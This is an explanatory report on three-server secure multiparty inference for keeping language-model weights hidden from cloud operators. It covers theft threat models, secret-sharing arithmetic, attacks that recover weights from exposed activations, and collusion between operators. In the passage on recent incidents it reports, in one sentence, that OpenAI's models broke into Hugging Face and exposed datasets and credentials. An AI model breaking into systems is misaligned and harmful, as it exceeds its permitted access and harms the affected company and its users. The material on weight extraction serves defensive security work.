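# Three-server secure inference as a way to hide model weights from cloud operators

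## Why weights are exposed on rented machines

Three-server secure inference is a cryptographic way to run an AI model on other companies' computers without handing the model to any one of them. It belongs to secure multiparty computation (MPC), a family of protocols that let several parties compute a function of secret inputs and learn nothing beyond the agreed output. Cryptographers have worked on such protocols since the 1980s but have tried them on large language models only in the last few years. They are trying this because a computer running a model today normally holds the whole model in its memory in readable form.

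### What weights are and why a copy is valuable

A language model consists of an architecture, which is the order and layout of its mathematical operations, and weights, which are the numbers used in those operations. Training sets the weights by running the model over an enormous body of text and adjusting them a little at a time to improve the model's predictions. According to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security firm Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, the largest models have between hundreds of billions and a few trillion weights. Anyone who has both the weights and the architecture can run the model.

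Someone who steals a model's weights avoids nearly all the cost of developing it. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running stolen weights requires computing power, and RAND put the cost of that at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words). The thief also needs the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal. These figures are for 2023 models, but the cost gap is unlikely to have closed since.

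A stolen copy also runs outside its owner's control. The owner can refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse and close accounts only when requests pass through its own service. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) accordingly treats protecting weights from theft as one of two ways to prevent misuse, alongside safeguards on the model that customers use. Nobody can recall copies once they are out, so hiding weights from cloud operators is useful only for models whose developers keep the weights secret.

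### Encryption stops where computing begins

Owners encrypt weights when they are stored on disk (encryption at rest) and when they are sent between data centres (encryption in transit). This protects the weights except while the model is running.

A server normally decrypts a model's weights before running the model, because it can't do the necessary arithmetic on weights encrypted in the ordinary way. For example, one step in a neural network might multiply the inputs 2 and 3 by the weights 0.5 and −1, add the products, 2 × 0.5 + 3 × (−1) = −2, and pass the result to the next layer. If 0.5 were encrypted, multiplying the encrypted number by 2 would produce noise. The server therefore loads the decrypted weights into the memory of its accelerators, the graphics chips or similar processors that do most of the computation, where they normally stay for as long as the service runs. Pattern Labs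 and Anthropic state that inference, the computing of answers by a trained model, requires full access to the inputs, outputs and weights. They add that homomorphic encryption, a technique for calculating on encrypted data, was still too immature in 2025 for the scale and speed that AI models require.

Anyone who can read that memory can copy the model. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, which RAND expects to make unauthorised copying easier to notice or prevent. On a rented machine, though, the company that runs the network is best placed to notice, so the size of the weights gives little protection if that company does the copying.

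### Whose machines they are

Many leading models run outside their developers' own buildings, so guarding those buildings is not enough to protect the weights. Cloud companies rent out machines and accelerators on which model owners build their own services. They also sell access to models through their own interfaces, as Amazon does with Bedrock, Google with Vertex AI and Microsoft with Azure.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced the company's flagship model and listed Microsoft Azure and AWS Bedrock as channels alongside OpenAI's own. AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) followed on 8 September and credited Bedrock's own inference engine with the service's performance and security. Microsoft began offering the model to a limited set of customers through its Foundry platform. AWS is the clearer example of an outside host because Microsoft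 has been OpenAI's close partner for years. Neither cloud company's announcement described how it guards the weights. Microsoft's listed encryption in transit and at rest among the controls it offers customers, but did not mention encryption during use.

### Who could read the memory

The operator is the company or institution that runs the server. Four kinds of attacker could get at the memory of its machines:

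- An administrator on the operator's staff, with login rights or a key to the server room, who looks where he should not. The danger from insiders was a point on which the experts whom RAND consulted came to agree.
- An intruder who has broken into the operator's systems and gained an administrator's powers. RAND counts 38 ways of getting closer to a model's weights, from unpatched software and bribery to a $180 USB cable that gives its owner remote control of a device.
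- The operator itself, acting as a company and with its management's approval.
- A state that compels the operator, by law or by force. RAND mostly assumes a foreign state working in secret, and warns that owners will find it much harder to secure weights in a country whose intelligence services use state power on their own soil.

People disagree most about the risk from the operator itself. In the post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Oliver Habryka, who runs the web forum LessWrong, argued that a company's weights are at most as secure as the firms that host them. He pointed to a promise in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the company's published safety rules, to protect its weights against corporate espionage teams. Amazon, Google and Microsoft host Claude, and all three have reason to want a rival's model. Habryka guessed there was a 50%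 chance that at least one of them had a team capable of the theft, and about a 6% chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within a year.

Anthropic's deputy head of information security, Jason Clinton, replied that the company's protections apply to cloud deployments as they do to all others. A colleague of his held that the policy left this kind of attack out of scope, and doubted that executives at a cloud company would approve one. Another critic objected that the theft would be a felony and that the damage to a company caught at it would far exceed any gain. Anthropic replaced the version of the policy in dispute in February 2026, so the question of compliance has lapsed, but the number of insiders is still relevant. Habryka estimated that 2,000 to 3,000 people are insiders if the term covers everyone with access to systems that process the weights, whereas readers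 of the policy had imagined 50 to 100. His opponent did not believe that thousands of people at the partner companies had authorised access to the weights. Both may be right, because people can have access to the machines that hold the weights without having permission to read them.

Cloud operators try to lock their own staff out of rented machines. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of AWS's Nitro System, which AWS designed to prevent any access by its personnel. They note that outsiders find such a claim hard to verify, though a third party has examined this one. Such measures hinder a curious administrator more than they hinder the company that designs and maintains them.

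### RAND's security levels

The usual standard for weight security is RAND's five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each defined by the kind of attacker a system can probably withstand.

| Level | What the system can probably withstand | Who that includes |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists; untargeted mass attacks |
| SL2 | Opportunistic attacks by professionals, with moderate effort | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority jobs |
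| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies that can mount more than 100 such operations a year |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | The most capable states |

RAND lists minimum measures for each level. SL1 includes best-effort encryption of the weights. SL2 adds encryption in transit and proper key management, and SL3 reduces the number of people and programs that can access the weights. SL4 is the first level at which RAND calls for protecting the weights while the model computes, using hardware protection called confidential computing where it is available. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker judged that the leading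 laboratories were not on course even to have the option of SL5.

At the lower security levels, RAND also counts the cloud operator as part of the defence. For SL1, physical security consists of the cloud provider's data centres. This is sensible for a small company, whose own server room would probably be less secure. Three-server inference is instead designed for the possibility that any single operator might try to steal the weights.

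### Has it happened?

Apparently, no one has publicly documented a theft of model weights from a cloud operator. RAND describes one irreversible leak of a leading model, arguably two, citing press reports about Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. Neither leak is known to have come from a cloud operator's machines.

Recent incidents have mostly involved assets other than model weights. According to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026), the security firm Symantec set up a decoy AI service and logged more than 127,000 outside requests, many of them from people looking for models to use without paying. Such attackers use a model without copying its weights. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that US agencies warned about six China-based firms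 that imitated American models by collecting their answers, which requires no access to the servers' memory. According to ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for others, in July 2026, and the breach exposed internal datasets and user credentials.

The lack of a known case is weak evidence of safety. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. An operator that copies its own machine's memory may also leave no trace that the model owner could find. The case for splitting the weights therefore rests on what an operator can do.

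### The three-server arrangement

Multiparty computation can protect weights while a model is running, which ordinary encryption cannot. *PUMA* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2023) describes a system with one model owner, one client (the person or program that sends the prompt) and three computing servers. The owner splits every weight into three random-looking numbers, called shares, that add up to the weight, and gives each server two of the three. A single server's shares don't reveal the weight, but any two servers could rebuild it together. The client splits the prompt in the same way. The servers then work through the model layer by layer, exchanging messages as they go, and send shares of the answer to the client, which adds them up. To keep the weights hidden from cloud operators, each server must have a different operator, and no two operators may combine their shares. Cryptographers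 call this second condition the non-collusion assumption. All three operators can still see the model's architecture, because it determines which operations their servers carry out.

Dong and colleagues at the Chinese company Ant Group wanted to protect users of services such as ChatGPT, whose prompts reach the company that owns the model, rather than to stop cloud operators from stealing weights. Most papers on secure inference also aim to protect prompts, and they discuss weights mainly as something the company does not want to send to its customers. This report focuses on protecting the weights, with prompt privacy as a welcome by-product.

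This changes which protocols are useful. If the model owner's own server takes part in the computation and holds the weights in plain form, a protocol can still hide the prompt from that server. But if the server runs on a rented machine, the weights are still exposed to the machine's operator. To keep the weights from operators, every rented machine must hold only shares. The client also becomes a potential attacker, because the model's answers reveal something about the model. Dong and colleagues state that their system does not defend against attacks that exploit this.

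### Terms for trust and cost

A semi-honest server follows the protocol but studies everything it sees to learn the others' secrets. An administrator who copies one server's memory and changes nothing fits this description. A malicious server may depart from the protocol in any way, such as by sending false numbers or stopping its responses at a chosen moment. An operator, a state, or an intruder with full control of a machine could do this. The system of Dong and colleagues protects against a semi-honest attacker who controls at most one of the three servers.

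A round is one exchange of messages that must finish before the computation can continue. Rounds slow the computation because even the shortest message takes time to arrive. If a message takes 10 milliseconds to get from one server to another, a computation with 1,000 sequential rounds spends 10 seconds waiting, in addition to the time needed for arithmetic and for transmitting large amounts of data.

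Some of the work does not depend on the prompt. When the servers in Dong and colleagues' system multiply two secret numbers, each adds a random number to its result to disguise it. The three random numbers sum to zero, so the product still comes out right. The servers can prepare these numbers before the prompt arrives, in the offline phase. The client waits only for the online phase, which starts when the prompt arrives. Both phases cost money, and since each multiplication uses up fresh random numbers, a busy service has to keep producing them.

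## How three servers compute with weights none of them can see

A language model's arithmetic consists mostly of additions and multiplications, and three servers can do both on shares without reconstructing the original numbers. Araki, Furukawa and colleagues introduced the low-traffic method that Dong and colleagues later applied to language models in *High-Throughput Semi-Honest Secure Three-Party Computation with an Honest Majority* (2016). They tested it on encryption and password checks. Three 20-core servers on a fast local network processed more than 7 billion elementary logic operations a second, which showed that computing on shares did not have to be impractically slow.

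### Splitting the weights

The servers calculate with whole numbers from 0 to 2⁶⁴ − 1. After the largest number they start again at 0, as a clock does after twelve. Mathematicians call this arithmetic modulo 2⁶⁴, or mod 2⁶⁴, and ordinary processors do it natively because they work on 64-bit numbers. To split a weight w, the owner draws two numbers w₀ and w₁ at random from the whole range and computes a third:

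w₂ = w − w₀ − w₁ mod 2⁶⁴

Server 0 receives w₀ and w₁, server 1 receives w₁ and w₂, and server 2 receives w₂ and w₀. Cryptographers call this replicated secret sharing because each share is stored on two servers.

As an example with smaller numbers, suppose the servers work mod 256 and the weight is 7. The owner draws 100 and 50 as the first two shares, so the third is 7 − 100 − 50 = −143, which is 113 mod 256. The three shares add up to 263, which is 7 mod 256.

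Server 0 learns nothing about the weight from 100 and 50, because the owner drew both independently of it. Server 1 holds 50 and 113, and it also learns nothing, even though the 113 depends on the weight. For any pair (a, b) that server 1 might hold and any weight w, exactly one draw produces that pair: w₁ = a and w₀ = w − a − b. All draws are equally likely, so every pair has probability 1 in 256², or 1 in 2¹²⁸ at full size, whatever the weight is. Server 1 knows only that the weight is 163 plus a missing number, and each of the 256 possible missing numbers gives a different weight, so more computing power would not help it. The same reasoning applies to server 2. A server may already know that most weights in a trained model are close to zero, but it learns nothing more from its shares.

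Two servers together hold 100, 50 and 113, and can add them to get the weight. They don't have to break a key, and the protection is lost all at once when they pool their numbers.

The owner needs fresh random numbers for every weight. If it used the same w₀ and w₁ for two weights, a server holding both third shares could subtract one from the other and learn the difference between the weights. In practice, software expands a short secret seed into a long stream of random-looking numbers, which also reduces the amount of data to send. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Inference for Quantized BERT Models*, describe a sender and a receiver who agree on a seed and each generate the same share from it, so that only the remaining share has to be sent. With three shares, the owner could send server 0 only two seeds and send the w₂ values in full to the other two servers. Secrecy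 then depends on nobody being able to predict the stream without the seed, which everyday encryption also assumes.

The owner must split the weights on a machine it trusts, because that machine holds them in plain form. If the owner trained the model on rented accelerators, the weights were also in those machines' memory, and splitting them later can't undo a copy made then. After delivering the shares, the owner can disconnect until it has a new version of the model to split, because it takes no part in computing answers.

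### Multiplying two hidden numbers

The servers can add two hidden numbers without communicating. Each server adds its shares of the two numbers and then holds shares of their sum. The servers can also multiply a hidden number by one that everyone knows, with each server multiplying its own shares by the known number.

Multiplying two hidden numbers is harder, because the product of (x₀ + x₁ + x₂) and (w₀ + w₁ + w₂) has nine terms, and a term such as x₀ × w₁ needs a server that holds both factors. If each server held only one share of each number, none could compute it. With two shares each, at least one server can compute every term, and the servers divide the nine among themselves so that each computes three:

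zᵢ = xᵢ × wᵢ + xᵢ₊₁ × wᵢ + xᵢ × wᵢ₊₁

Suppose the hidden input to the weight 7 is 5, with shares (200, 30, 31). The product should be 35.

| Server | Shares of w | Shares of x | Local calculation | Result mod 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100, 50 | 200, 30 | 200 × 100 + 30 × 100 + 200 × 50 = 33,000 | 232 |
| 1 | 50, 113 | 30, 31 | 30 × 50 + 31 × 50 + 30 × 113 = 6,440 | 40 |
| 2 | 113, 100 | 31, 200 | 31 × 113 + 200 × 113 + 31 × 100 = 29,203 | 19 |

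The results add up to 291, which is 35 mod 256. No server has seen 7, 5 or 35.

Each server now holds one share of the product but needs two for the next multiplication, so each passes its result to a neighbour. Server 1 sends to server 0, server 2 to server 1, and server 0 to server 2. Sending the bare results would leak information. Server 0 would receive 40, which equals 30 × 50 + x₂ × 50 + 30 × w₂, where only x₂ and w₂ are unknown to it. Of the 65,536 possible combinations of weight and input, only 512 fit that equation.

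To prevent this leak, each server adds a random number, called a mask, to its result before sending it. The three masks sum to 0 mod 256. With masks of 17, 90 and 149, the servers send 249, 130 and 168, which add up to 547, or 35 mod 256. Each server keeps the number it sent and receives one other, so server 0 holds 249 and 130, server 1 holds 130 and 168, and server 2 holds 168 and 249. These are replicated shares of 35, in the same form as the shares the servers started with.

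*MaSTer*, by Zbudila, Pohle and colleagues, describes servers that exchange secret keys once, in advance, and then compute their masks without communicating. In the usual construction there are three keys, and each server holds two of them. To make a mask, a server feeds each of its keys and a running counter into a function that produces random-looking numbers, then subtracts one output from the other. Across the three servers, each key's output is added once and subtracted once, so the masks add up to zero. The server that receives a masked number lacks one of the two keys used to make the mask, so it can't remove it.

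Each server therefore sends one 8-byte message per multiplication. All three messages travel at the same time, so the multiplication takes one round. In the version for single bits that Araki and colleagues tested, each server sends one bit per multiplication. When the servers must also detect one that cheats, each sends 7 bits, according to *High-Throughput Secure Three-Party Computation with an Honest Majority* (Furukawa, Lindell and colleagues, 2023).

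*ABY3 Multiplication and Array Shuffling* (Hu, 2023) gives a formal proof, checked step by step by software, that a three-party multiplication protocol of this family is secure against a semi-honest server. The standard way to prove such a claim is to write a simulator, a program that knows only one server's own inputs and outputs. The proof then shows that the simulator can generate messages indistinguishable from those the server receives. If a program without access to the secrets can produce the messages, the messages can't contain the secrets. The proof covers only the mathematical protocol, so a faulty random number generator or a programming error in a real installation could still leak weights.

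### From one product to a whole layer

A neural network layer multiplies many inputs by many weights and adds up the products. Suppose the second product is the weight −2 times the input 3. The servers represent −2 as 254, since the two are equal mod 256. If the shares of the weight are (10, 200, 44) and those of the input are (90, 120, 49), the servers' local results are 132, 168 and 206. Each server adds its result to its earlier one, mod 256, which gives 108, 208 and 225. These add up to 541, which is 29 mod 256, the same as 35 − 6.

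Each server now adds one mask and sends one number, even though the output involved two weights. With 4,096 weights it would still send one number, because it sums its local results before sending anything. More generally, Lu and colleagues state that under replicated sharing, the traffic of a matrix multiplication depends only on the size of its output.

For a whole layer, write W for the table of weights, or matrix, and X for the inputs, with one column for each token position in the text. The layer's output is Y = WX, and server i computes

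Zᵢ = WᵢXᵢ + WᵢXᵢ₊₁ + Wᵢ₊₁Xᵢ

A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 16.8 million weights. For each token position, a server sends 4,096 numbers of 8 bytes each, about 33 kilobytes. Sending a number for every weight would take 134 megabytes. For a 100-token prompt, each server sends about 3.3 megabytes for the layer, still in a single round, because it can send all the outputs together.

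Traffic per weight falls as layers get wider, because doubling a layer's width quadruples the number of weights but only doubles the traffic. Local arithmetic still grows with the number of weights, and each server does two matrix products where an unprotected server would do one. The formula has three products, but a server can reduce them to two by adding Wᵢ and Wᵢ₊₁ in advance.

The rule is less favorable for long prompts. The attention step of a language model relates every token position to every other, so part of its output is a table with one row and one column per position. Doubling the prompt's length quadruples the traffic for that table.

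### Fractions in whole-number arithmetic

Weights and activations are fractions such as 0.5, while the shares are whole numbers. Fixed-point encoding converts the fractions to whole numbers by multiplying every value by the same large factor and rounding. Dong and colleagues use a factor of 2¹⁸, or 262,144, so 0.5 becomes 131,072.

Multiplying two encoded numbers applies the scale factor of 2¹⁸ twice. For example, 0.5 is encoded as 131,072, and 131,072 × 131,072 is about 17.2 billion, which is 0.25 × 2³⁶. The servers must divide this product by 2¹⁸ to get 65,536, the proper encoding of 0.25. This division is called truncation because it drops the last 18 binary digits. Without it, a product of four numbers would need 72 binary digits for its fraction alone, and the servers have only 64 for each number.

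Truncation is awkward because the servers can't just divide their own shares. For example, the shares 249, 130 and 168 represent the number 35, because they add up to 547 and the arithmetic drops multiples of 256. Dividing 35 by 4 and rounding down gives 8, but dividing each share the same way gives 62, 32 and 42, which add up to 136. The extra 128 is a quarter of the 512 dropped from the original sum, and it stays in the result because it isn't a multiple of 256.

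Zbudila and colleagues describe how ABY3, a framework for private machine learning, shortens numbers held as three shares. The servers regroup the three shares into two, because two shares can be shortened separately with only a small risk of a large error, and then split the result three ways again. This takes one more round, and each server sends at most one more number per output. The answer is usually exact or off by one in the last place. The risk of a large error falls as the servers leave more spare bits above the largest value they expect. Lu and colleagues give an example in which 16-bit values need a 64-bit range, with 32 of those bits serving only to keep large errors rare.

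The risk adds up over a large model. According to Zbudila and colleagues, 64 digits would not be enough for networks with more than about 10¹² multiplications if values were spread evenly over their permitted range. They expect values in real networks to be much smaller, and advise checking each model. Dong and colleagues tested three versions of GPT-2 and found that protecting the model changed its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by at most 0.02. Fixed-point arithmetic evidently did little harm in these models, though they are tiny by current standards.

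### From the prompt to the answer

The client's program first turns the prompt into token numbers, each of which stands for an entry in the model's vocabulary. An ordinary server uses each number to look up a row of the embedding table. The row is the list of values the model starts with for that token. A server that read a particular row would learn the token, so in Dong and colleagues' system the servers instead compare the hidden token number with every number in the vocabulary. This gives them shares of a list that has a 1 at the token's position and zeros everywhere else. They multiply this list by the hidden table to get shares of the right row, without learning which row it was.

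Lu and colleagues avoid that work by having the model owner publish the embedding table, so the client can look up the rows itself. This is reasonable for their purpose, which is to protect users of a small model. It doesn't work for an owner who wants to keep all the weights secret, because the embedding table is part of the weights.

The servers run the model one layer at a time. They start each layer with shares of its weights and of the previous layer's output, and they finish with shares of its own output, which they use as input to the next layer. Between matrix products, they also have to compute nonlinear functions, such as the softmax that turns attention scores into proportions. They approximate these functions with long series of multiplications and comparisons, which take up most of the running time.

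After the last layer, the servers hold shares of a score for every token that could come next. They send these to the client, which adds them to recover the scores and picks a token. To produce a longer answer, the client splits the chosen token into shares for the servers, as it did with the prompt, and the servers run the model again.

### Why the activations must be hidden too

Hiding the weights while leaving the activations visible would save an enormous amount of work. If every server could see an input x, it could multiply its own shares of the weights by x, and because

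Wx = W₀x + W₁x + W₂x

the results would already be shares of the output. The multiplication would need no messages at all. The servers would then exchange shares to make the output visible and would compute the nonlinear function on it in the ordinary way. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference*, report speed-ups of tens of times for systems that reveal activations to the client for this reason.

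But anyone who sees a layer's inputs and outputs can calculate its weights. In the earlier example, a network multiplied the inputs 2 and 3 by the weights 0.5 and −1 and added the results to get −2. Someone who sees only the inputs and the output knows that 2a + 3b = −2, which many pairs of weights satisfy. If the next inputs are 1 and 1 and the output is −0.5, they also know that a + b = −0.5. Only a = 0.5 and b = −1 satisfy both equations, so two observations are enough to find the two weights.

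A layer with 4,096 inputs takes 4,096 observations. Each token position supplies one, so a server could collect enough from one prompt of 4,096 tokens or from 41 prompts of 100 tokens. The observations must be independent, meaning that none is just a combination of the others. If they are, the matrix X has an inverse, and the server computes

W = YX⁻¹

This yields all 16.8 million weights in the layer at once, because the same inputs feed every output. An ordinary computer can do the few hundred billion arithmetic operations required in seconds or minutes. If all the activations are visible, the same prompts also expose the other layers. Layers with wider inputs need proportionally more token positions, which a busy service would supply quickly. Rounding makes the equations slightly inexact, but a server can compensate by collecting extra equations.

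If the server has fewer observations than the layer's width, infinitely many weight matrices fit them, so it can't determine the weights uniquely. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) relies on this to protect a cloud company's model from its customers, by letting the customer's side see a layer's results for fewer inputs than the layer's width. Such a limit can work for a fixed set of inputs, but it would not work for a server that keeps handling new prompts, because its number of observations only goes up. Even before that number reaches the width, the server can work out the layer's output for any combination of inputs it has already seen.

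Several research groups have tried to keep most of the speed by revealing the activations in scrambled order. Many nonlinear functions treat every value the same way regardless of position, so one party can compute them on a shuffled list and return the results for the others to put back in order. A list of 100 values has about 10¹⁵⁷ possible orders, and a model's lists are longer, so guessing the order is infeasible.

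Li and colleagues showed that an attacker doesn't have to guess the shuffled order. If two lists contain almost the same values in different orders, the attacker can match each value in one with the nearest value in the other. Getting two such lists would normally require inputs that differ only very slightly, which is difficult with text because there is nothing between one token and the next. But the tiny random errors of truncation make the activations differ by small enough amounts. After matching many lists, the attacker solves for the weights as before. The recovered weights are also shuffled, but consistently from layer to layer, so the copied model computes the same answers.

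The attack recovered weights close to the originals on Pythia-70m and GPT-2, two small language models, for about one dollar's worth of queries. Li and colleagues did not test it on large models, where it would need more queries, but the linear algebra is the same. They analyzed a client attacking a model owner, and say that the attack also applies to systems with three parties. A server operator could choose the inputs by opening a customer account.

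Revealing the outputs of only some of the weights is dangerous for the same reason. *SLIP* (Refael, Hakim and colleagues, 2024) divides a model between a trusted machine, which keeps the most valuable part of the weights, and an untrusted one, which does most of the computing. The trusted machine adds random noise to each result before sending it, because the untrusted machine could otherwise use the results to work out the withheld weights.

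The owner could protect the weights without hiding the prompt's text. If the servers knew the token numbers, each could read the matching rows from its shares of the embedding table instead of comparing each token with the whole vocabulary. This would save some work, and the values in those rows and all later activations would remain hidden, but the three operators would see what the owner's customers type. Everything the model computes from the embedding table onwards would still have to stay in shares.

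### What changes when the weights are public

Much of this work is unnecessary if the weights are public, as they are for open models. Users of these models may want to hide only their prompts from the company that runs the machine. Many users must rely on such a company. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of $0.55 million to $1 million for a cluster that can run Kimi K3, a large open model.

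*Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) describes a protocol for this situation that uses two servers, which must not collude. It runs about 11 to 14 times faster than SIGMA, an earlier system for private inference, and the servers do no more work than they would for an unprotected prompt. A client can use Llama 2-70B with 179 megabytes of local storage, instead of the 140 gigabytes needed to run the model locally.

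Hiding the input is much easier when the servers know the weights. In a simplified case, a client splits its input into two random-looking parts, x = x₀ + x₁, and sends one to each of two servers that know W. One server computes Wx₀ and the other Wx₁, using the same software and chips they use for any other customer, and the client adds the results. The servers exchange no messages, and neither learns x.

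Merbaum and colleagues use only one server. Their client adds a random mask to its input, sends the masked input to the server, and subtracts the mask's effect from the result. Calculating that effect would normally take as much work as multiplying the input by the weights. The client avoids most of this work by building its masks from a fixed set of patterns, whose products with the public weights anyone can compute in advance. The client computes the nonlinear functions itself.

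These designs do not work for secret weights, because they give each server the weights in plain form. In Merbaum and colleagues' design, the client also sees the inputs and outputs of every matrix multiplication. If the weights were secret, the client could collect 4,096 independent input-output pairs and solve for the weights.

The factor of 11 to 14 is only a rough estimate of the overhead of keeping weights secret. Zbudila and colleagues describe SIGMA as a system of two computing parties plus a trusted dealer, a third party that prepares large amounts of random data for them. It therefore differs from Gupta and colleagues' protocol in more than the secrecy of the weights, and also from a system with three equal servers.

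### What the servers still learn

All three operators can see the model's architecture, including the number of layers, the size of each, the size of the vocabulary and the type of nonlinear function. Anyone who knows the sizes can calculate the total number of weights. If the design is already published, this disclosure does not harm the owner. A company that treats its architecture as a trade secret would have to disclose it to three operators, and a thief who later obtained two servers' shares would not have to work out how the weights fit together.

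The servers also see the prompt's length, because the number of token positions determines the size of their messages. The client could hide the exact length by padding the prompt with filler, but the servers would have to compute on the filler too. The servers can count the tokens in the answer, since each takes another pass through the model. They see when requests arrive and, unless the client uses a relay, from which network address.

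To avoid revealing anything else, the servers must follow the same steps whatever the hidden values are. A program that ran one calculation for negative numbers and another for positive ones would reveal the sign to the server running it. Dong and colleagues' system approximates GELU, a nonlinear function, by dividing it into four ranges. The servers compute the formula for every range, multiply each result by a hidden 0 or 1, and add the products, so that only the result for the correct range remains. The need to follow the same steps rules out some shortcuts that large models depend on. In a mixture-of-experts model, for example, each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, and the activations determine which ones. The servers must either do extra work to hide this choice or reveal it, which also reveals some information about the prompt and the weights that determined it.

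## Who could bring two servers' shares together

The weights stay secret only if nobody combines two servers' shares. This non-collusion assumption has to hold for outsiders who gain control of two servers as well as for the operators, and the arithmetic does not enforce it. Combining the shares would leave no trace in the service itself, because the servers would go on answering prompts correctly.

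The thieves may not have to move much data. If the owner sends server 0 seeds instead of full shares, an insider there could write everything server 1 lacks on a slip of paper and pass it on, because a typical seed is only 16 bytes long. If the owner sends full shares, the thieves have to move 8 terabytes for a model with a trillion weights. That is slower and easier to notice, so the owner should probably send full shares, even though seeds are smaller.

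Copied shares also remain useful for as long as the weights do. An administrator could copy server 0's shares before leaving the company, and an intruder could copy server 2's shares two years later. If they combined their shares, they could rebuild the model, even though nobody had controlled two servers at the same time.

### Agreements between operators

Papers on secure inference often address collusion in a single sentence. In *Silent Guardians*, Li and Zhang (2026) run decision trees on two servers. They suggest AWS and Azure as operators and consider collusion unlikely in practice because the two are independent organisations. *MORSE* (2024), a scheme for computing on data split between two clouds, argues in more detail that a cloud that reveals its share gives its rival evidence of a data leak. The rival could then take legal action and win over the first cloud's customers, so neither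 cloud wants to reveal its share first.

This is plausible when two boards of directors make the decision, but less so if both companies want the weights. If two cloud operators had each obtained a competitor's model, neither could easily report the other without implicating itself.

*Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality* (2017) proposes contracts that would make such pacts unstable, though it deals with clouds that agree on wrong results. A cloud caught colluding pays a heavy fine, which goes to the honest cloud as a reward. The clouds could respond with a secret contract that punishes any cloud that defects. A further contract therefore waives the fine for only one cloud, provided it reports the pact while appearing to go along with it. Fines depend on detection, however. A customer can check a suspicious result by recomputing it, but this wouldn't reveal that two clouds had exchanged shares,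 because their answers would still be correct. The model's owner would have to hope for an informer, and a large enough reward might tempt one to come forward.

An operator that wants to steal the weights already has its own shares and could bribe one employee at another operator for that company's shares, without any agreement between the two companies. Commercial rivalry wouldn't prevent this.

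### One flaw, one supplier, one state

Most of the other ways to bring two servers' shares together depend on something the servers have in common. All three must follow the same protocol, so they will probably run the same program on similar operating systems and drivers. An intruder who finds a previously unknown flaw in that software can use it on the second server as easily as on the first. The servers also constantly accept messages from one another, which gives an intruder on one a way to attack another.

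*Secret Key Recovery in a Global-Scale End-to-End Encryption System* (Connell, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes how the messaging service Signal tries to avoid this. Signal splits the keys to users' backups between Azure, Google Cloud and AWS, and relies on a different type of protected hardware in each. An attacker would have to find flaws in different designs before Signal noticed the first one and replaced the affected machines. The design in *Accelerating 2PC-based ML with Limited Trusted Hardware* (Nawaz, Gulati and colleagues) also uses hardware from several vendors, in case a designer or someone in the supply chain has built in a backdoor.

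If all three servers run the same inference program, using different chips doesn't help against a mistake in that program. Separately written programs would help, but someone would have to pay for three of them and keep their messages compatible.

Two operators may also depend on the same company for administration, logins or backups, or rent their machines from the same cloud. Speed is one reason to do so, because protocols of this kind perform far better over a local network than over long distances, according to *Fast Networks for High-Performance Distributed Trust* (2025). The paper suggests that this is why some users accept weaker arrangements, such as letting one administrator run the entire application. If all three servers are in one data centre, the company that runs the building can physically reach all of them. The paper seeks a design for such data centres that keeps the parties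 independent.

Keeping the shares out of one government's reach is harder than keeping them under separate administrators. Nawaz and colleagues built their prototype on Azure and AWS, which have different administrators but belong to two American companies, so one government could order both to hand over their shares. Adding Google as the third operator would not change this. This may not matter much to an American owner of the weights, since the same government could demand them from the owner directly. An owner elsewhere would need operators in three countries, and would have to consider whether any two of those countries' intelligence services work together.

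### The owner's own account

Even if an owner rents its three servers from three different clouds, its engineers may be able to log in to all of them with one deployment account. Someone who takes over that account can copy the shares or install an update that sends them out, without help from the clouds or access to the well-guarded machine that holds the original weights. Connell and colleagues treat an insider with this kind of access as a separate type of attacker, who can start and stop machines and change their software but can't touch the hardware.

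In *Reflections on trusting distributed trust*, Dauterman, Fang and colleagues (2022) address the general problem of how a single organisation, which is only one party, can build a system whose parts fail independently. They propose combining secure hardware with an append-only log, a record to which people can add entries but not remove them. All three operators could use such a log to see which software the owner had installed, and secure hardware could prevent anything else from running. An enclave around each server would therefore protect against the owner's staff as well as the operator's.

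The other solution is to have independent organisations run the servers, with their own administrators and no login for the owner. *Flock*, by Kaviani, Tan and colleagues, describes how application providers currently recruit such partners through business deals, a slow, expensive manual process that is impractical for many developers. It proposes setting up separately trusted servers on demand instead. In a design of this type described by IBM Research, access keys stop strangers from starting a user's servers, and the servers authenticate the user before they work on sensitive data. This arrangement is cheaper to set up, but a thief who can impersonate the user still has a way into every server.

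### Why shared weaknesses dominate the risk

A simple calculation shows how much shared weaknesses matter. The figures are illustrative and do not come from real incidents. Suppose an attacker breaches each server with a probability of 5% a year, independently of the others. The probability that at least two fall in the same year is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725

or about 0.7%. The first term covers the three ways in which exactly two servers can fall, and the second covers the case where all three do. On these assumptions, three servers are about seven times safer than one. The true advantage would be larger, because two thieves who each breach one server may never find each other.

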